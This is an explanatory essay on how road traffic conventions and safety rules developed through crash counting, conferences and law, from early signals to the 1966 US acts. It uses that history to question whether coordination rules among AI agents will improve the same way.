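# How road traffic rules were corrected by crashes and law, and how far the comparison with AI agents holds

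## Driving rules as conventions, and the comparison with AI agents

Two drivers approach each other on a road just wide enough for both. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide if one keeps left and the other right. Road rules settle choices like this among strangers, so philosophers and economists use them as the standard example of a convention, a regular way of acting that each person follows because the others do, though another way would have worked as well. Road rules also have a reputation for having been improved as people learned from crashes, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) base a hopeful forecast on that reputation.

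### The left/right game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes the two drivers with a small table. Each driver gets 1 if the two pass each other and 0 if they do not. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

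This is the simplest coordination game, a situation in which all parties gain by matching their choices and several matches are possible. It has two Nash equilibria, both drivers on the left and both on the right, in which neither driver can do better by changing sides alone. If both are on the left and one moves to the right, that driver's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, summarises a paper by the economist Robert Sugden that adds a third equilibrium, in which each driver picks a side with a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose driver B keeps left with probability q. Driver A's expected payoff is then q from keeping left and 1 − q from keeping right, and these are equal only when q is one half. Drivers who choose this way collide half the time. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if A thinks q is even 0.51, left becomes the better choice, and the same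 holds for B.

The table gives no reason to prefer driving on the left or the right, and the world uses both. Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004) reported that traffic drives on the left in 17 per cent of the world's area, where about 32 per cent of its people live.

### Lewis's account of convention

David Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, explained how strangers come to choose the same side of the road, and most philosophers still start from his account. A driver who has crossed the United States and seen many cars on the right and none on the left infers that almost everyone there drives on the right. The driver also infers that the person in the oncoming car has seen a similar pattern. Each keeps right because each expects the other to, even if nobody ever agreed to do so, and every safe pass adds another precedent. Without such expectations, drivers would have to get out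 and negotiate whenever two vehicles met, as the economist Young (1996) remarks in *The Economics of Convention*.

Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population that faces the same kind of situation again and again. R is a convention when five conditions hold and are common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on:

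1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Each person expects the others to conform.
3. All have approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would have the same conditional preference for some other regularity, which nobody could follow together with R.

The fifth condition reflects the fact that driving on the right is arbitrary. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow for occasional exceptions, and critics have since attacked almost every part of it. *David Lewis On Convention* (1975) denies that a convention must have a possible alternative. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. Lewis replied that conventions tend to become norms, since anyone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences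 and usually their own. The dispute matters little for the side of the road, because drivers have both of these reasons to keep to the correct side.

### Rules that need agreement and rules that restrain

Traffic law contains more than conventions in this sense, and Lewis's discussion of the police shows how to tell which rules are conventions. American drivers who keep left risk a fine, which gives them a second reason to keep right. Lewis argued that the fine makes no important difference, because if the other drivers were on the left, he would drive there too, whatever the highway patrol did. In his view, punishment is unnecessary when it supports the convention and too weak to matter when it goes against it.

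Speed limits and drink-driving laws fail that test. A driver in a hurry may well break the limit on a road where everyone else obeys it, and the prospect of a fine often decides the matter. A second table, with numbers chosen for illustration, gives the structure:

| | B drives moderately | B drives fast |
|---|---|---|
| A drives moderately | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A drives fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by driving fast, because A saves the time while B bears part of the danger. B is in the same position, so both drive fast and each ends up with 1 instead of the 2 they would have had if both had driven slowly. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It fails Lewis's fourth condition, because when everyone else obeys the limit, the last driver would rather speed. Drink-driving is even more one-sided, because a sober driver gets nothing in return for the risk a drunk driver imposes. The Manitoba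 Law Reform Commission made a similar distinction between the standardised rules that keep traffic flowing and restraint and common sense, which it called the most important ingredients of safe driving.

Rules about who yields are mostly the same kind of convention as rules about which side of the road to drive on. At a narrow point, one driver must go while the other waits. *Convention for One* (2026), a note on the philosophy of convention, calls this a complementary coordination game. Lewis thought it differed from choosing a side only in how the actions are described. If the action is "wait if and only if you are the one going downhill", both drivers do the same thing, and the payoff table looks like the one for left and right. The drivers' interests still conflict somewhat because each would rather go first, but both prefer any orderly passage to a collision or a standoff.

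Such a rule can exist without any law. The Press's *Right-Of-Way On Hills* (1969) reported that the signs committee of New Zealand's National Roads Board had chosen to leave priority on hills to courtesy, to avoid complicating the regulations. The article also complained that many drivers seemed to have forgotten the courtesy.

### What a crash can correct

When someone driving fast kills a pedestrian, the death is evidence about speed, because a slower car would have done less harm whatever other drivers were doing. With enough such cases and some measure of how much people drive, officials can tell whether to raise or lower the speed limit. But each driver gains a little by breaking the better limit, so correcting it requires legislators to change the law and police to enforce it.

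A head-on collision between a driver who kept left and one who kept right shows only that they chose different sides, and even a thousand such collisions would not show that either side is inherently wrong. Drivers in the minority still have reason to switch, because they collide more often. Safe passes also push drivers toward the majority side, just as crashes do, and they are far more common. Young models conventions as the product of many accumulated precedents and uses the history of driving sides in Europe as an illustration.

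Once everyone keeps to one side, experience does almost nothing more to correct the choice, even if the other side would be slightly better. One of Lewis's games shows how the risk of a mismatch can keep people at a worse option. Two players get 3 each if both choose the first option and 1 each if both choose the second. A player who chooses the first option alone loses 26, while one who chooses the second alone gets 0. If q is the chance that the other player will choose the first option, choosing it is better only when 3q − 26(1 − q) is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above 0.9. A player who is 80 per cent sure that the other will choose the first option should still choose the second. That is why a country that wants to change sides must move all its drivers at once, as Sweden did in 1967.

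Crashes can, however, reveal gaps in a convention. In Lewis's example, I rang you yesterday, the line failed, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line fails again. The precedent could mean that the same person rings back (me) or that the original caller does (you). Drivers at a junction without a clear priority rule are in the same position. Officials learn from repeated collisions there that a rule is missing, and almost any clear rule would be an improvement.

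The claim that accidents corrected the rules of the road is strongest for rules of restraint. For rules that only need agreement, accidents mostly show that a rule is needed and where.

### AI agents as strangers

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with limited human direction, such as a program that books appointments or orders stock. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the boundary with other AI systems is not sharp. They expect large numbers of agents to act as people's assistants and representatives, and so to deal with one another.

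Suppose a patient's AI agent, built by one firm, contacts a clinic's booking agent, built by another, and the connection fails before either side has a confirmation. The patient's agent follows the rule that whoever opened the exchange tries again. The clinic's agent follows the rule that the clinic always tries again. Either rule would work if both agents followed it, but here both agents retry and the patient ends up with two appointments. If each agent had followed the other's rule, both would have waited and the patient would have had none.

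Hammond and colleagues use the term miscoordination for cases where parties with the same aim fail to fit their actions together. People have solved this problem before. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents soon settled into a habit where the original caller rang back. Newcomers heard about the habit or picked it up, and it lasted about a decade.

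The two booking agents had no such history together. Zero-shot coordination means acting well with a new partner without practicing together first. It is hard because, as in the left/right game, agents that train together can settle on any of several equally good habits. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes these habits as arbitrary handshakes. They work within the team but fail with agents from a separate training run, even one that used the same algorithm.

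People in a new situation often choose whatever option stands out, as when two friends who have lost each other in a city both head for a famous landmark. Lewis called this salience. It depends on people noticing the same things. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) defines its problem as one in which the agents share no such outside cues. Work on this problem also usually assumes that every agent knows the situation exactly and knows that the others do, much as Lewis's definition requires. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that this assumption rarely holds in complex real settings.

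In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained agents to direct their visual attention to the same conspicuous objects and report better results with unknown partners. This is close to salience in Lewis's sense.

Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. If agents share an aim and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. The booking agents could do this as soon as the connection returned. Miscoordination would remain a problem where decisions must be made in a split second, or where communicating would take too many resources or reveal private information. Traffic is one such setting. In an experiment in the same report, language models that had learned US and Indian rules for yielding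 to ambulances mostly failed to clear a path.

### The argument from the road

The comparison can be stated as an argument. Strangers on the road needed shared rules, and the first ones were poor. As crashes accumulated, people learned from them and improved the rules. AI agents from different makers are also strangers who need shared rules. Their failures will accumulate too, so the conventions between them will improve in the same way.

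Bill Gates, a cofounder of Microsoft, argued more broadly in July 2023 that people responded to cars with speed limits, safety standards, licensing requirements and drunk-driving laws rather than a ban, Fortune (2023) reported. In a longer extract on the website OODA Loop, he begins with the first car crash and likens the present to the time before speed limits and seat belts. Gates seems to have grown more worried since, judging by the title of MIT Technology Review's *Bill Gates says we've passed AI's danger thresholds. Now what?*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes a related position without relying on the comparison with roads. It treats AI accidents as those of an ordinary technology and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

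Gates was writing about AI in general, and the measures he named restrain people or set standards, so none of them is a convention in Lewis's sense. The best evidence in the argument about AI agents therefore comes from one kind of rule and is applied to another. The argument also depends on the correction loop working for agents as it did for drivers. In that loop, a harm is reported and explained, a rule or program is changed, and the change reaches everyone concerned. The loop for drivers had four properties that the loop for agents may not share.

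Road rules were corrected slowly. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a New York cab ran over and killed a man named Bliss in 1899. American road deaths kept rising until the 1970s, when they averaged more than 50,000 a year. Legislators had decades to argue, and lessons from one decade's cars usually still applied to the next decade's. Developers can correct or replace an AI agent within weeks, but what they learned from the old version may not apply to the new one.

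Correction also depended on human judgement. A driver who saw that following a rule was about to cause a crash could brake or wave the other car through. After a crash, police and courts decided what had gone wrong; the driver who killed Bliss was charged with manslaughter and acquitted. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that human error persists even in self-driving cars, but has moved from driving to coding, where it stays hidden until something triggers it and is far harder to mitigate.

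Drivers mostly fail independently of one another, for example by driving drunk, although fog or a badly designed junction can catch many at once. Separate failures add up to a toll that is fairly steady from year to year, so officials can measure whether a new rule has lowered it. AI agents that are copies of one program share its defects, so a single flaw can make many of them fail at once or in the same way, which is called a correlated failure.

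Finally, each crash harmed only a small part of society. At the peak, American roads killed about 137 people a day, mostly in crashes with few victims. The public came to accept these deaths in exchange for mobility, which helps to explain why correction took so long. But society could learn from crashes because no single one did enough damage to stop people from studying it and changing the rules. Whether the same is true of AI agents depends on how much harm a failure shared by many agents could do before anyone corrects it.

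## How crashes were counted and how slowly the counts changed the rules

The process of correcting road rules starts with an injury or a death. In the first years of the motor vehicle, officials responded to each death with an inquest or a trial about that death alone.

In August 1869 Mary Ward, an Irish scientist, fell from an experimental steam car, which ran over her. Roads & Bridges, an American trade magazine, calls her the first person to die in a motor vehicle collision. On 17 August 1896 Bridget Driscoll became the first person in Britain to die in a collision with a petrol car. Driscoll, a labourer's wife aged 44, was visiting Crystal Palace in south-east London with her teenage daughter when a car giving demonstration rides hit her. BBC News' *How the UK's first fatal car accident unfolded* (2010) reports that the country then had little more than a handful of petrol cars.

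The inquest lasted about six hours, and witnesses disagreed about the speed. One compared the car to a fire engine, while the driver, Arthur Edsall, claimed four miles an hour. His passenger alleged that Edsall had altered the engine to go faster, but another cab driver examined the car and said its low-speed belt held it to 4.5 miles an hour. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, reports that the jury returned a verdict of accidental death and that the coroner hoped such a thing would never happen again. London News Online's *Bridget was the first of 500,000 UK road deaths* adds that Edsall had been driving for three weeks and needed no licence. The evidence could have supported a rule about speed or about untrained drivers, but the inquest had no power to make either, and one death could not show which mattered more.

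In 1899 a New York cab killed Henry Bliss, who had just stepped off a streetcar and turned to help a woman down. The driver was acquitted, and passengers went on stepping down into moving traffic. Connecticut passed the first American motor vehicle law two years after Bliss's death, and other states soon followed. *Hands Off the Wheel* (Pearl, 2020) describes these laws as attempts to manage a new technology through licences and traffic rules, and does not trace them to any particular death.

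### What the American figures show

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives the number of road deaths and the miles driven for every year from 1900 to 2024. These are some of its figures:

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 36 | 0.1 | 36.00 |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 2.6 | 45.33 |
| 1924 | 18,400 | 104.8 | 17.55 |
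| 1966 | 50,894 | 925.9 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,259.8 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,025.7 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294.0 | 1.19 |

The fatality rate, measured in deaths per 100 million miles driven, peaked in 1909, and annual deaths peaked 63 years later, in 1972. Between 1909 and 1966 the rate fell to about an eighth, but Americans drove about 357 times as many miles in 1966 as in 1909, so annual deaths rose about 43-fold. Between 1972 and 2024 miles driven rose 2.6-fold while the rate fell to little more than a quarter, so annual deaths fell by 29 per cent.

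The choice of measure can reverse the apparent trend. In the 1920s Herbert Hoover, then US Secretary of Commerce, called a series of national meetings on road safety. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Statistics*, dated January 1926, found that deaths per 100,000 registered cars fell from 182 in 1917 to 100 in 1924, while deaths per 100,000 people rose from 9.0 to 15.7. The number of cars had grown so much that the average resident was in greater danger even though deaths per car fell. The committee wrote that the growing number of vehicles was no excuse for the growing number of deaths.

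Much besides traffic rules changed during the long fall in the rate, so the rules may not explain all of it. The rate had already dropped by 61 per cent between 1909 and 1924, before the United States had a model traffic code. States were passing their own laws in those years, which may have helped. City engineers were also rebuilding streets. They found that giving kerbs at junctions a wider curve, with a radius of 12 to 15 feet instead of 4 or 5, let drivers turn right without swinging into the next lane. Many country roads still had a high crown, a hump along the middle left from the days of horse-drawn vehicles, which encouraged drivers to keep near the centre and close to oncoming traffic. Roads & Bridges reports that the 1924 conference's construction committee recommended lowering it.

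Cars improved too. Windscreen wipers were not standard equipment in 1924. With better medical care, some people survived injuries that would once have killed them, which lowers the death count even if crashes are just as common and violent.

The overall death rate also depends on which roads people use. Suppose, for illustration, that city streets have 6 deaths per 100 million miles driven and separated highways have 2. If people do half their driving on each, the overall rate is 4. If they later do three quarters of it on highways, the rate falls to 3, although neither kind of road has become safer.

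Some of the sharpest changes in the series have no obvious connection with rules. Deaths fell by 18 per cent between 1937 and 1938, although the miles driven barely changed. In 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans drove 11 per cent fewer miles than the year before, but road deaths rose by 7 per cent. An official who had introduced a new rule at the start of 1938 or 2020 could easily have misjudged its effect.

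### From crash to rule in 1924

The series gives totals, but nobody can tell from a total which rule to change. To find that out, somebody has to report each crash, an office has to tabulate the reports, and investigators have to work out why the crashes happen. Somebody then has to propose a remedy, and legislators or highway officials have to adopt it. It reaches drivers through police, licence examiners and road signs.

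In December 1924, twenty states did not require anyone to collect crash data, according to Roads & Bridges. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924) asked every state to make one agency responsible for receiving crash reports. It also wanted the law to require people to report serious crashes and to penalize those who didn't. The agency would tabulate the reports and regularly send the results to courts and traffic officials. The conference listed eighteen headings for each crash, from the hour and the weather to the driver's experience and the speed of the cars. It also recommended spot maps, on which officials would mark each crash to find where crashes clustered.

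The state-by-state survey behind these proposals, in the conference's *Appendix to the Report of the Committee on Statistics* (1924), shows how crash reporting fell short. Michigan's highway department collected crash reports from outside the cities in 1923 but stopped in 1924 because no law required anyone to make them. Indiana's department believed it recorded every death on its roads but probably no more than a fifth of all accidents.

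Some states collected accident reports because of concern about their own liability. Minnesota's highway department heard only of accidents for which the state might be liable. Massachusetts highway engineers had been reporting accidents since 1894, mainly to protect the state against claims about defective roads, and had never compiled statistics from the reports. Fear of lawsuits also affected what people would report, and Indiana printed on its forms that nobody could use them in a damage suit.

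Crash reports were also of little use if nobody analyzed them. Maine's state police filed theirs alphabetically, without statistics or a map. To find the most dangerous bend in the state, an official would have had to read the whole file.

Maryland had a working system for using crash records to correct its roads. Its road commission marked each crash on a map with a coloured pin. When pins gathered around one point, staff investigated and might clear the view, flatten the crown of the road, or widen and bank the curve. These changes required no legislation, and drivers did not need to learn anything new. Connecticut's motor vehicle department shared a similar map with highway engineers and local police. Crashes are good evidence about particular places because a dangerous junction produces similar collisions again and again.

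Officials were quick to credit these systems with saving lives. Maryland pointed out that in one year its registered vehicles had increased by 19.5 per cent and its recorded accidents by only 4.5 per cent. But deaths per registered car were falling across the country, so some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. Pennsylvania's accident count had not fallen, and its officials thought that people were reporting more accidents rather than having more. Better reporting, the first step of the loop, can raise the count even when roads are getting safer.

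Massachusetts had a stronger case. It recorded 582 deaths in 1919 and 578 in 1923, while registrations more than doubled, from 247,183 to 577,883. The state attributed this to strict driver examinations and to taking licences away from offenders. Deaths per 100,000 vehicles fell from 235 to 100, while the national figure fell only from 130 to 109. The state and national counts may not cover exactly the same deaths, and Massachusetts started with a much higher rate. Even so, its decline was enough larger than the national one to suggest that licensing helped.

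Even the number of deaths depended on how clerks classified them. The Department of Commerce assigned each collision to the heavier vehicle, so it recorded deaths from a train hitting a car as railway deaths. On that basis the statistics committee counted 17,566 automobile deaths in 1924, but estimated that motor vehicles were involved in about 20,000. The Federal Highway Administration's modern series gives 18,400 for the same year.

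The states controlled the last steps from crash counts to new rules. President Calvin Coolidge told the 1924 conference that Congress could not regulate local traffic and should instead spread the best experience from each part of the country. The second conference, in March 1926, therefore endorsed the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that each state could choose to adopt.

Hoover gave that meeting some evidence that such laws worked. He cited a study in which the accident hazard was 25 to 30 per cent lower in states with modern motor vehicle laws. New York had also recorded 10 per cent fewer accidents in the first year of its new law, while the country as a whole had apparently recorded at least 5 per cent more. He admitted that the exact effect was hard to determine because so many factors were at work (National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, 1926). States that passed modern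 laws may also have had better roads or more police, and one good year in one state could be chance.

### The trouble with causes

The 1924 conference had asked for a study of the causes of accidents. When the study committee reported in 1926, Hoover summed up its answer by saying that very little was known about what caused any particular accident. The committee could not even judge how much was due to people and how much to machines or roads. The statistics committee complained that the cause given on the report form was often not a cause at all, or was only one of several.

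Suppose a man drives too fast in the rain, on worn tyres, round a badly banked bend, and hits a truck parked without lights. Changing any one of these things might have prevented the collision. A police officer who has to enter a single primary cause will probably write "speed". After a thousand such reports, people who read the tables will recommend slower driving, and hardly any of them will think of fixing the bend.

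The lists of crash causes that circulated at the time were mostly judgements about who was to blame. An article in The New Republic described nearly 3,000 cases reported to the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, the car makers' association. Fast driving ranked first among the causes, followed by violating the rules of the road and then inattention. A legislator could learn from this list that drivers broke the rules, but not whether the rules were good.

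A list of causes also lacks a comparison with the drivers who did not crash. Suppose 40 per cent of the drivers who crash at a junction were speeding. If 40 per cent of all drivers at the junction speed, speeders crash no more often than anyone else. If only 10 per cent speed, a speeder's risk is six times that of other drivers. Among 1,000 drivers with 10 crashes, for example, the 100 speeders would have 4 crashes (4 per cent) and the other 900 would have 6 (about 0.67 per cent). The crash reports would be identical in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by observing ordinary traffic.

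The study of road accidents developed slowly. Dickinson's *Report on Formation of Special Committee* (1927) announced that the Highway Research Board, an American research body, had agreed to set up a special committee on the causes and prevention of accidents. In 1930, the next National Conference on Street and Highway Safety still included accident records among its recommendations (*Ways and Means to Traffic Safety*, 1930). A 1936 newspaper article, *Human Factor in Accidents*, described a Massachusetts survey to which the federal government had contributed £80,000. The investigators reportedly watched more than two million motorists at dangerous points on the roads.

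Britain had the same difficulty earlier. In 1913 a committee on London's motor traffic complained that it could not get enough analytical information about accidents and their causes, according to Commercial Motor's *Motor Traffic in the Metropolis*.

### The acts of 1966 and the census of 1975

Because little could be said about what caused crashes, American safety campaigns resorted to appeals to drivers. The Federal Highway Administration recounts that the country held its first Safe Driving Day, which was meant to be free of accidents, on 15 December 1954. Officials also continued to improve roads. Weingroff (2021) explains in *A Moment in Time* that the car itself received much less attention. The industry supported safer roads and better drivers while making its cars larger and faster. After Ford advertised safety features in 1956 and the model did not sell, car makers stopped using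 safety as a selling point.

By then engineers knew a good deal about making cars safer. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, wrote a magazine article about this in 1959 and a book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in 1965. He told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that drivers would always make mistakes, and that the car should be a second line of defence when they did. In his account, the car first hits something, and then the people inside are thrown about. A car designed for the second event protects a drunk driver, a careless driver and the family in the other car equally well.

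This argument avoided the question on which the 1926 committee had got stuck, because investigators could see what injured the people in a car without knowing why it had crashed. The cause of the injuries is also much easier to find, since the injuries and the damaged interior can be examined after every crash.

The evidence for safer design had existed for about a decade, and a scandal helped get a law passed. General Motors had hired an investigator to find material that could discredit Nader, whose book attacked its Corvair model. Two men followed him into a Senate office building the day after he testified. When the subcommittee's chief counsel heard about this, he told the chairman, Abraham Ribicoff, that he thought a strong safety bill had just been passed. The company's president apologised to Nader at a televised hearing in March.

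The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill 76 to 0 in June, and the House passed its version 317 to 0 in August. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966, giving the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. He also signed a second act that set up a national framework for state safety programmes. Johnson said at the signing that the country still did not know for certain whether more accidents came from faulty brakes, soft shoulders, drunk drivers or deer. Two years later, a federal advisory committee still doubted the traditional causes, judging by the headline of The Harvard Crimson's *Report by Traffic Safety Commission Doubts Traditional 'Causes' of Accidents*.

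The national fatality rate gives some support to the view that the acts saved lives. It rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, then fell to 2.76 by 1982, an average drop of 4.2 per cent a year. But it had fallen at the same pace between 1946 and 1961, without any federal vehicle standards. The acts may have ended the rise of the early 1960s, or the rate may have been about to resume its earlier decline anyway. Further reductions could also have been harder once the easy improvements had been made, in which case matching the earlier pace was an accomplishment.

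The counting that the 1924 conference had asked for became national only in 1975, when the US Department of Transportation began an annual census of road deaths. The census records the type of crash, vehicle and road, and facts about the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, uses it for its yearly summaries, such as *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026).

Even this census depended on a decision about which deaths to count. Since 1976 the Federal Highway Administration's series has included only people who died within 30 days of the crash. For 1975 that series gives 45,500 deaths and IIHS gives 44,525, a difference of about 2 per cent that probably reflects the change of definition. Comparing the older 1975 figure with the 1976 figure would hide a small real increase in deaths.

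### Speed limits and the claims of drivers

The 1924 conference had some evidence about speed. Indiana's records suggested that nearly all serious accidents on its highways happened at comparatively high speeds. Illinois listed speed limits suited to road and traffic conditions among the main lessons of its accident reports. All of this evidence favored limiting speed, but it was weaker than it looked because neither state had measured how fast drivers who didn't crash were going.

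The conference nevertheless advised against an absolute speed limit in the countryside. It proposed that driving above 35 miles an hour should count as unreasonable unless the driver could prove otherwise. It also wanted state laws to stop towns from setting any limit below 15 miles an hour. It warned in its report that transport restrictions written without regard to economic needs had always failed.

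This was a compromise between safety and fast travel. Crash counts can help estimate how many lives a lower limit would save, but legislators still have to decide how much delay those lives are worth, and the people who are delayed vote and form associations. Like other rules of restraint, a speed limit also needs enforcing. IIHS found that speeding was a factor in 29 per cent of American road deaths in 2024, a century after the conference met.

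### Pedestrians and the use of the street

The people endangered by cars were the first to object to them in large numbers. In 1904 crowds in New York attacked cars at least thirteen times, often with stones, and police had to protect motorists on several streets. Pearl argues that the crowds were reacting to a real increase in danger, as cars joined streets already full of trolleys, bicycles and horses.

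Pedestrians still made up most of the dead twenty years later. Hoover told the 1924 conference that at least 65 per cent of the people using streets and roads at any moment were on foot. He said pedestrians owned the pavement and had equal rights with vehicles on the open street. He also thought motorists should drive as if everything else on the road had been born foolish. Most of the pedestrians killed in that decade were children, juveniles or young adults, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Herbert Hoover (1929-1933)*.

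The 1926 conference found that collisions with pedestrians accounted for 60 per cent of fatal accidents and were increasing much faster than other kinds. Drawing on committee reports from 1924, it recommended that cities require pedestrians to keep to marked crossings and safety zones and, where traffic was heavy, to cross only with the traffic, and that they fine those who disobeyed. Motorists had to let pedestrians use the crossings safely and with dignity. The 1924 conference had already asked for more playgrounds, partly to keep children off the streets.

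The same figures could have supported a very different rule. If most of the dead are pedestrians hit by cars, a city could keep the street open to walkers and make cars go slowly enough to stop for them, or it could clear the street for cars and confine walkers to its edges and crossings. Either rule would reduce collisions if everyone followed it. As in the left/right game, drivers and walkers had two ways to coordinate, and the deaths showed only that they had not settled on one.

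Unlike the choice between left and right, the rule confining walkers to crossings favoured one group over another. Drivers gave up little and got faster streets, while walkers lost the freedom to cross where they liked and children lost a place to play. The organisations that arranged and paid for the conferences included the American Automobile Association, the car makers' chamber, taxi owners, railways and insurers. Labour unions and women's clubs attended, but none of the sponsors existed to represent pedestrians. The people who would benefit most from the rule therefore had a large part in choosing it. This does not prove that the sponsors dictated the result, and many delegates surely believed that marked crossings would save lives.

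The modern census shows that safer roads have benefited people in vehicles more than pedestrians. Between 1975 and 2024, annual deaths among people in cars and other passenger vehicles fell by 26 per cent, from 30,785 to 22,713, according to IIHS. Pedestrian deaths fell by only 6 per cent, from 7,516 to 7,080. They had dropped to 4,109 by 2009 but have since risen by 72 per cent, while deaths in passenger vehicles have fallen slightly.

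The usual fatality rate gives little warning of such a change, because it divides total deaths by the distance vehicles travel. The Federal Highway Administration's series has no column for the distance people walk, so an official who sees more pedestrians dying cannot tell from it whether walking has become more dangerous or more people are walking.

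## Traffic signals and the Uniform Vehicle Code

When pins clustered around a bend on Maryland's crash map, engineers could bank the curve, and drivers had nothing to learn. A busy junction was harder to fix because two streams of traffic needed to use the same piece of road, so one had to wait. A signal can show drivers when to wait, provided that they all read it the same way. Crashes gave cities good reasons to put up signals but almost no guidance on what the colours should mean, and for years American cities used codes that contradicted each other.

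### The first signals

London had a traffic signal before it had cars. TfL, the city's transport authority, says more than 1,000 people a year were dying on London's roads at the time. In the months before the signal went up in Parliament Square, two members of Parliament were badly injured there and a traffic policeman died, according to Londonist's *Here's What The World's First Traffic Lights, In Westminster, Looked Like*. Pedestrians had relied on a constable's gestures, which The Times, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, called "often a very inadequate defense against accident".

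The signal went into use on 9 December 1868. John Peake Knight, a railway manager, had modelled it on train semaphores. A constable raised its two arms to halt traffic and lowered them to let it move, and after dark he used red and green gas lamps. Few people would have known what a raised arm meant, so the police commissioner, Richard Mayne, printed and distributed 10,000 pamphlets, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Street Light First Came to London, Disaster Ensued*. About a month later a gas explosion seriously injured a policeman, and London took the signal down.

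The casualties in Parliament Square were good evidence that the junction needed some kind of control, but not that red should mean stop, a convention Knight took from the railways. A month without a serious accident couldn't show whether the signal worked, because the junction had seen only a few serious accidents in the months before.

Cleveland usually gets the credit for the first permanent electric signal. Carpenter (2019) explains in Cleveland Magazine that the earlier signals in London and Salt Lake City were temporary. According to Transportation History's *1914* (2024), the city's director of public safety, Alfred Benesch, put four pairs of red and green lights into operation at Euclid Avenue and East 105th Street on 5 August 1914. An operator changed them with a switch. Their designer, the engineer James Hoge, also borrowed his colours from the railways, according to Smithsonian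 Magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight*.

American car deaths rose from 0.40 to 4.28 per 100,000 people between 1906 and 1914, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Touch and Go* (2015), which gives the rise as background to Cleveland's traffic signal. This tenfold increase explains why the city wanted to act, but a national figure could not help it choose which junction to control.

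Salt Lake City had arrived at the same two colours separately. The Los Angeles Times' *Shedding Light on the Complex History of Traffic Signals* repeats a local story that a man named Wire dipped old lamps in red and green watercolour at Christmas 1912, apparently because he found the colours festive. If the story is true, the two cities chose the same colours partly by luck.

A signal with only red and green gives drivers no warning before it changes. A car at 20 miles an hour covers about 29 feet a second. If the light changes when the car is 30 feet from the junction, the driver has about a second to notice and stop, while drivers on the other street are already starting. William Potts, a Detroit police officer, added a yellow light between the red and the green to warn of the change. The Library of Congress (2018) dates the yellow light to 1917 and his first four-way signal to 1920. The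 Henry Ford's *First Tri-Color, Four-Directional Traffic Signal, 1920* describes both features in the signal he made in 1920 for Woodward Avenue and Fort Street.

The Henry Ford, a museum near Detroit, credits the amber light with making driving safer. This is plausible even without a crash count, because anyone who watched the junction could see cars caught in the middle. Among early signals, Potts's light is probably the best example of experience improving a rule. But Potts drew on his experience as a policeman, not on accident statistics, which many states still lacked in 1924.

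### One colour with opposite meanings

In 1920 New York put up a traffic tower on Fifth Avenue near 42nd Street, where an officer in a booth at the top changed the lights. It was a gift from John A. Harriss, a wealthy physician and special deputy police commissioner in charge of traffic. According to a Women's Wear Daily explanation reproduced in Stuff Nobody Cares About's *Old New York In Photos #154*, traffic on Fifth Avenue moved on red and the side streets moved on green. Yellow stopped everyone so that the junctions could clear. A New York Times history quoted in Raymond De Felitta's *Fifth Avenue and 42nd St* gives white instead of red as the colour for go on Fifth Avenue. In both accounts, green stopped the avenue.

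In this code a colour stood for a street, not a command, and green meant that the side streets could go. A visitor from Cleveland who stopped on red and went on green would have been right on a side street, but only by chance. On the avenue, the same visitor would have stopped on red, when the side streets had stopped too, and driven on green into the crossing traffic.

Residents could not rely on the code everywhere either. One writer of the period, quoted in Stuff Nobody Cares About's *Old New York in Photos #19* (2012), complained that for a driver going north, a green light meant stop at 42nd Street and go on at 65th Street. In Chicago green meant stop. Some places used as many as fifteen colours or combinations of colours, including blue, purple and orange. Washington State Magazine reports that in 1920 Los Angeles installed five signals on Broadway that had arms marked "Stop" and "Go",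 small red and green lights, and bells that rang just before the arms changed.

The same magazine describes a dispute in Syracuse, New York, over which light should hang on top. In the 1920s, people in a mostly Irish neighbourhood kept vandalising the signals because red hung above green, which they saw as a symbol of British oppression. The order of the lights did not affect safety as long as it was the same everywhere.

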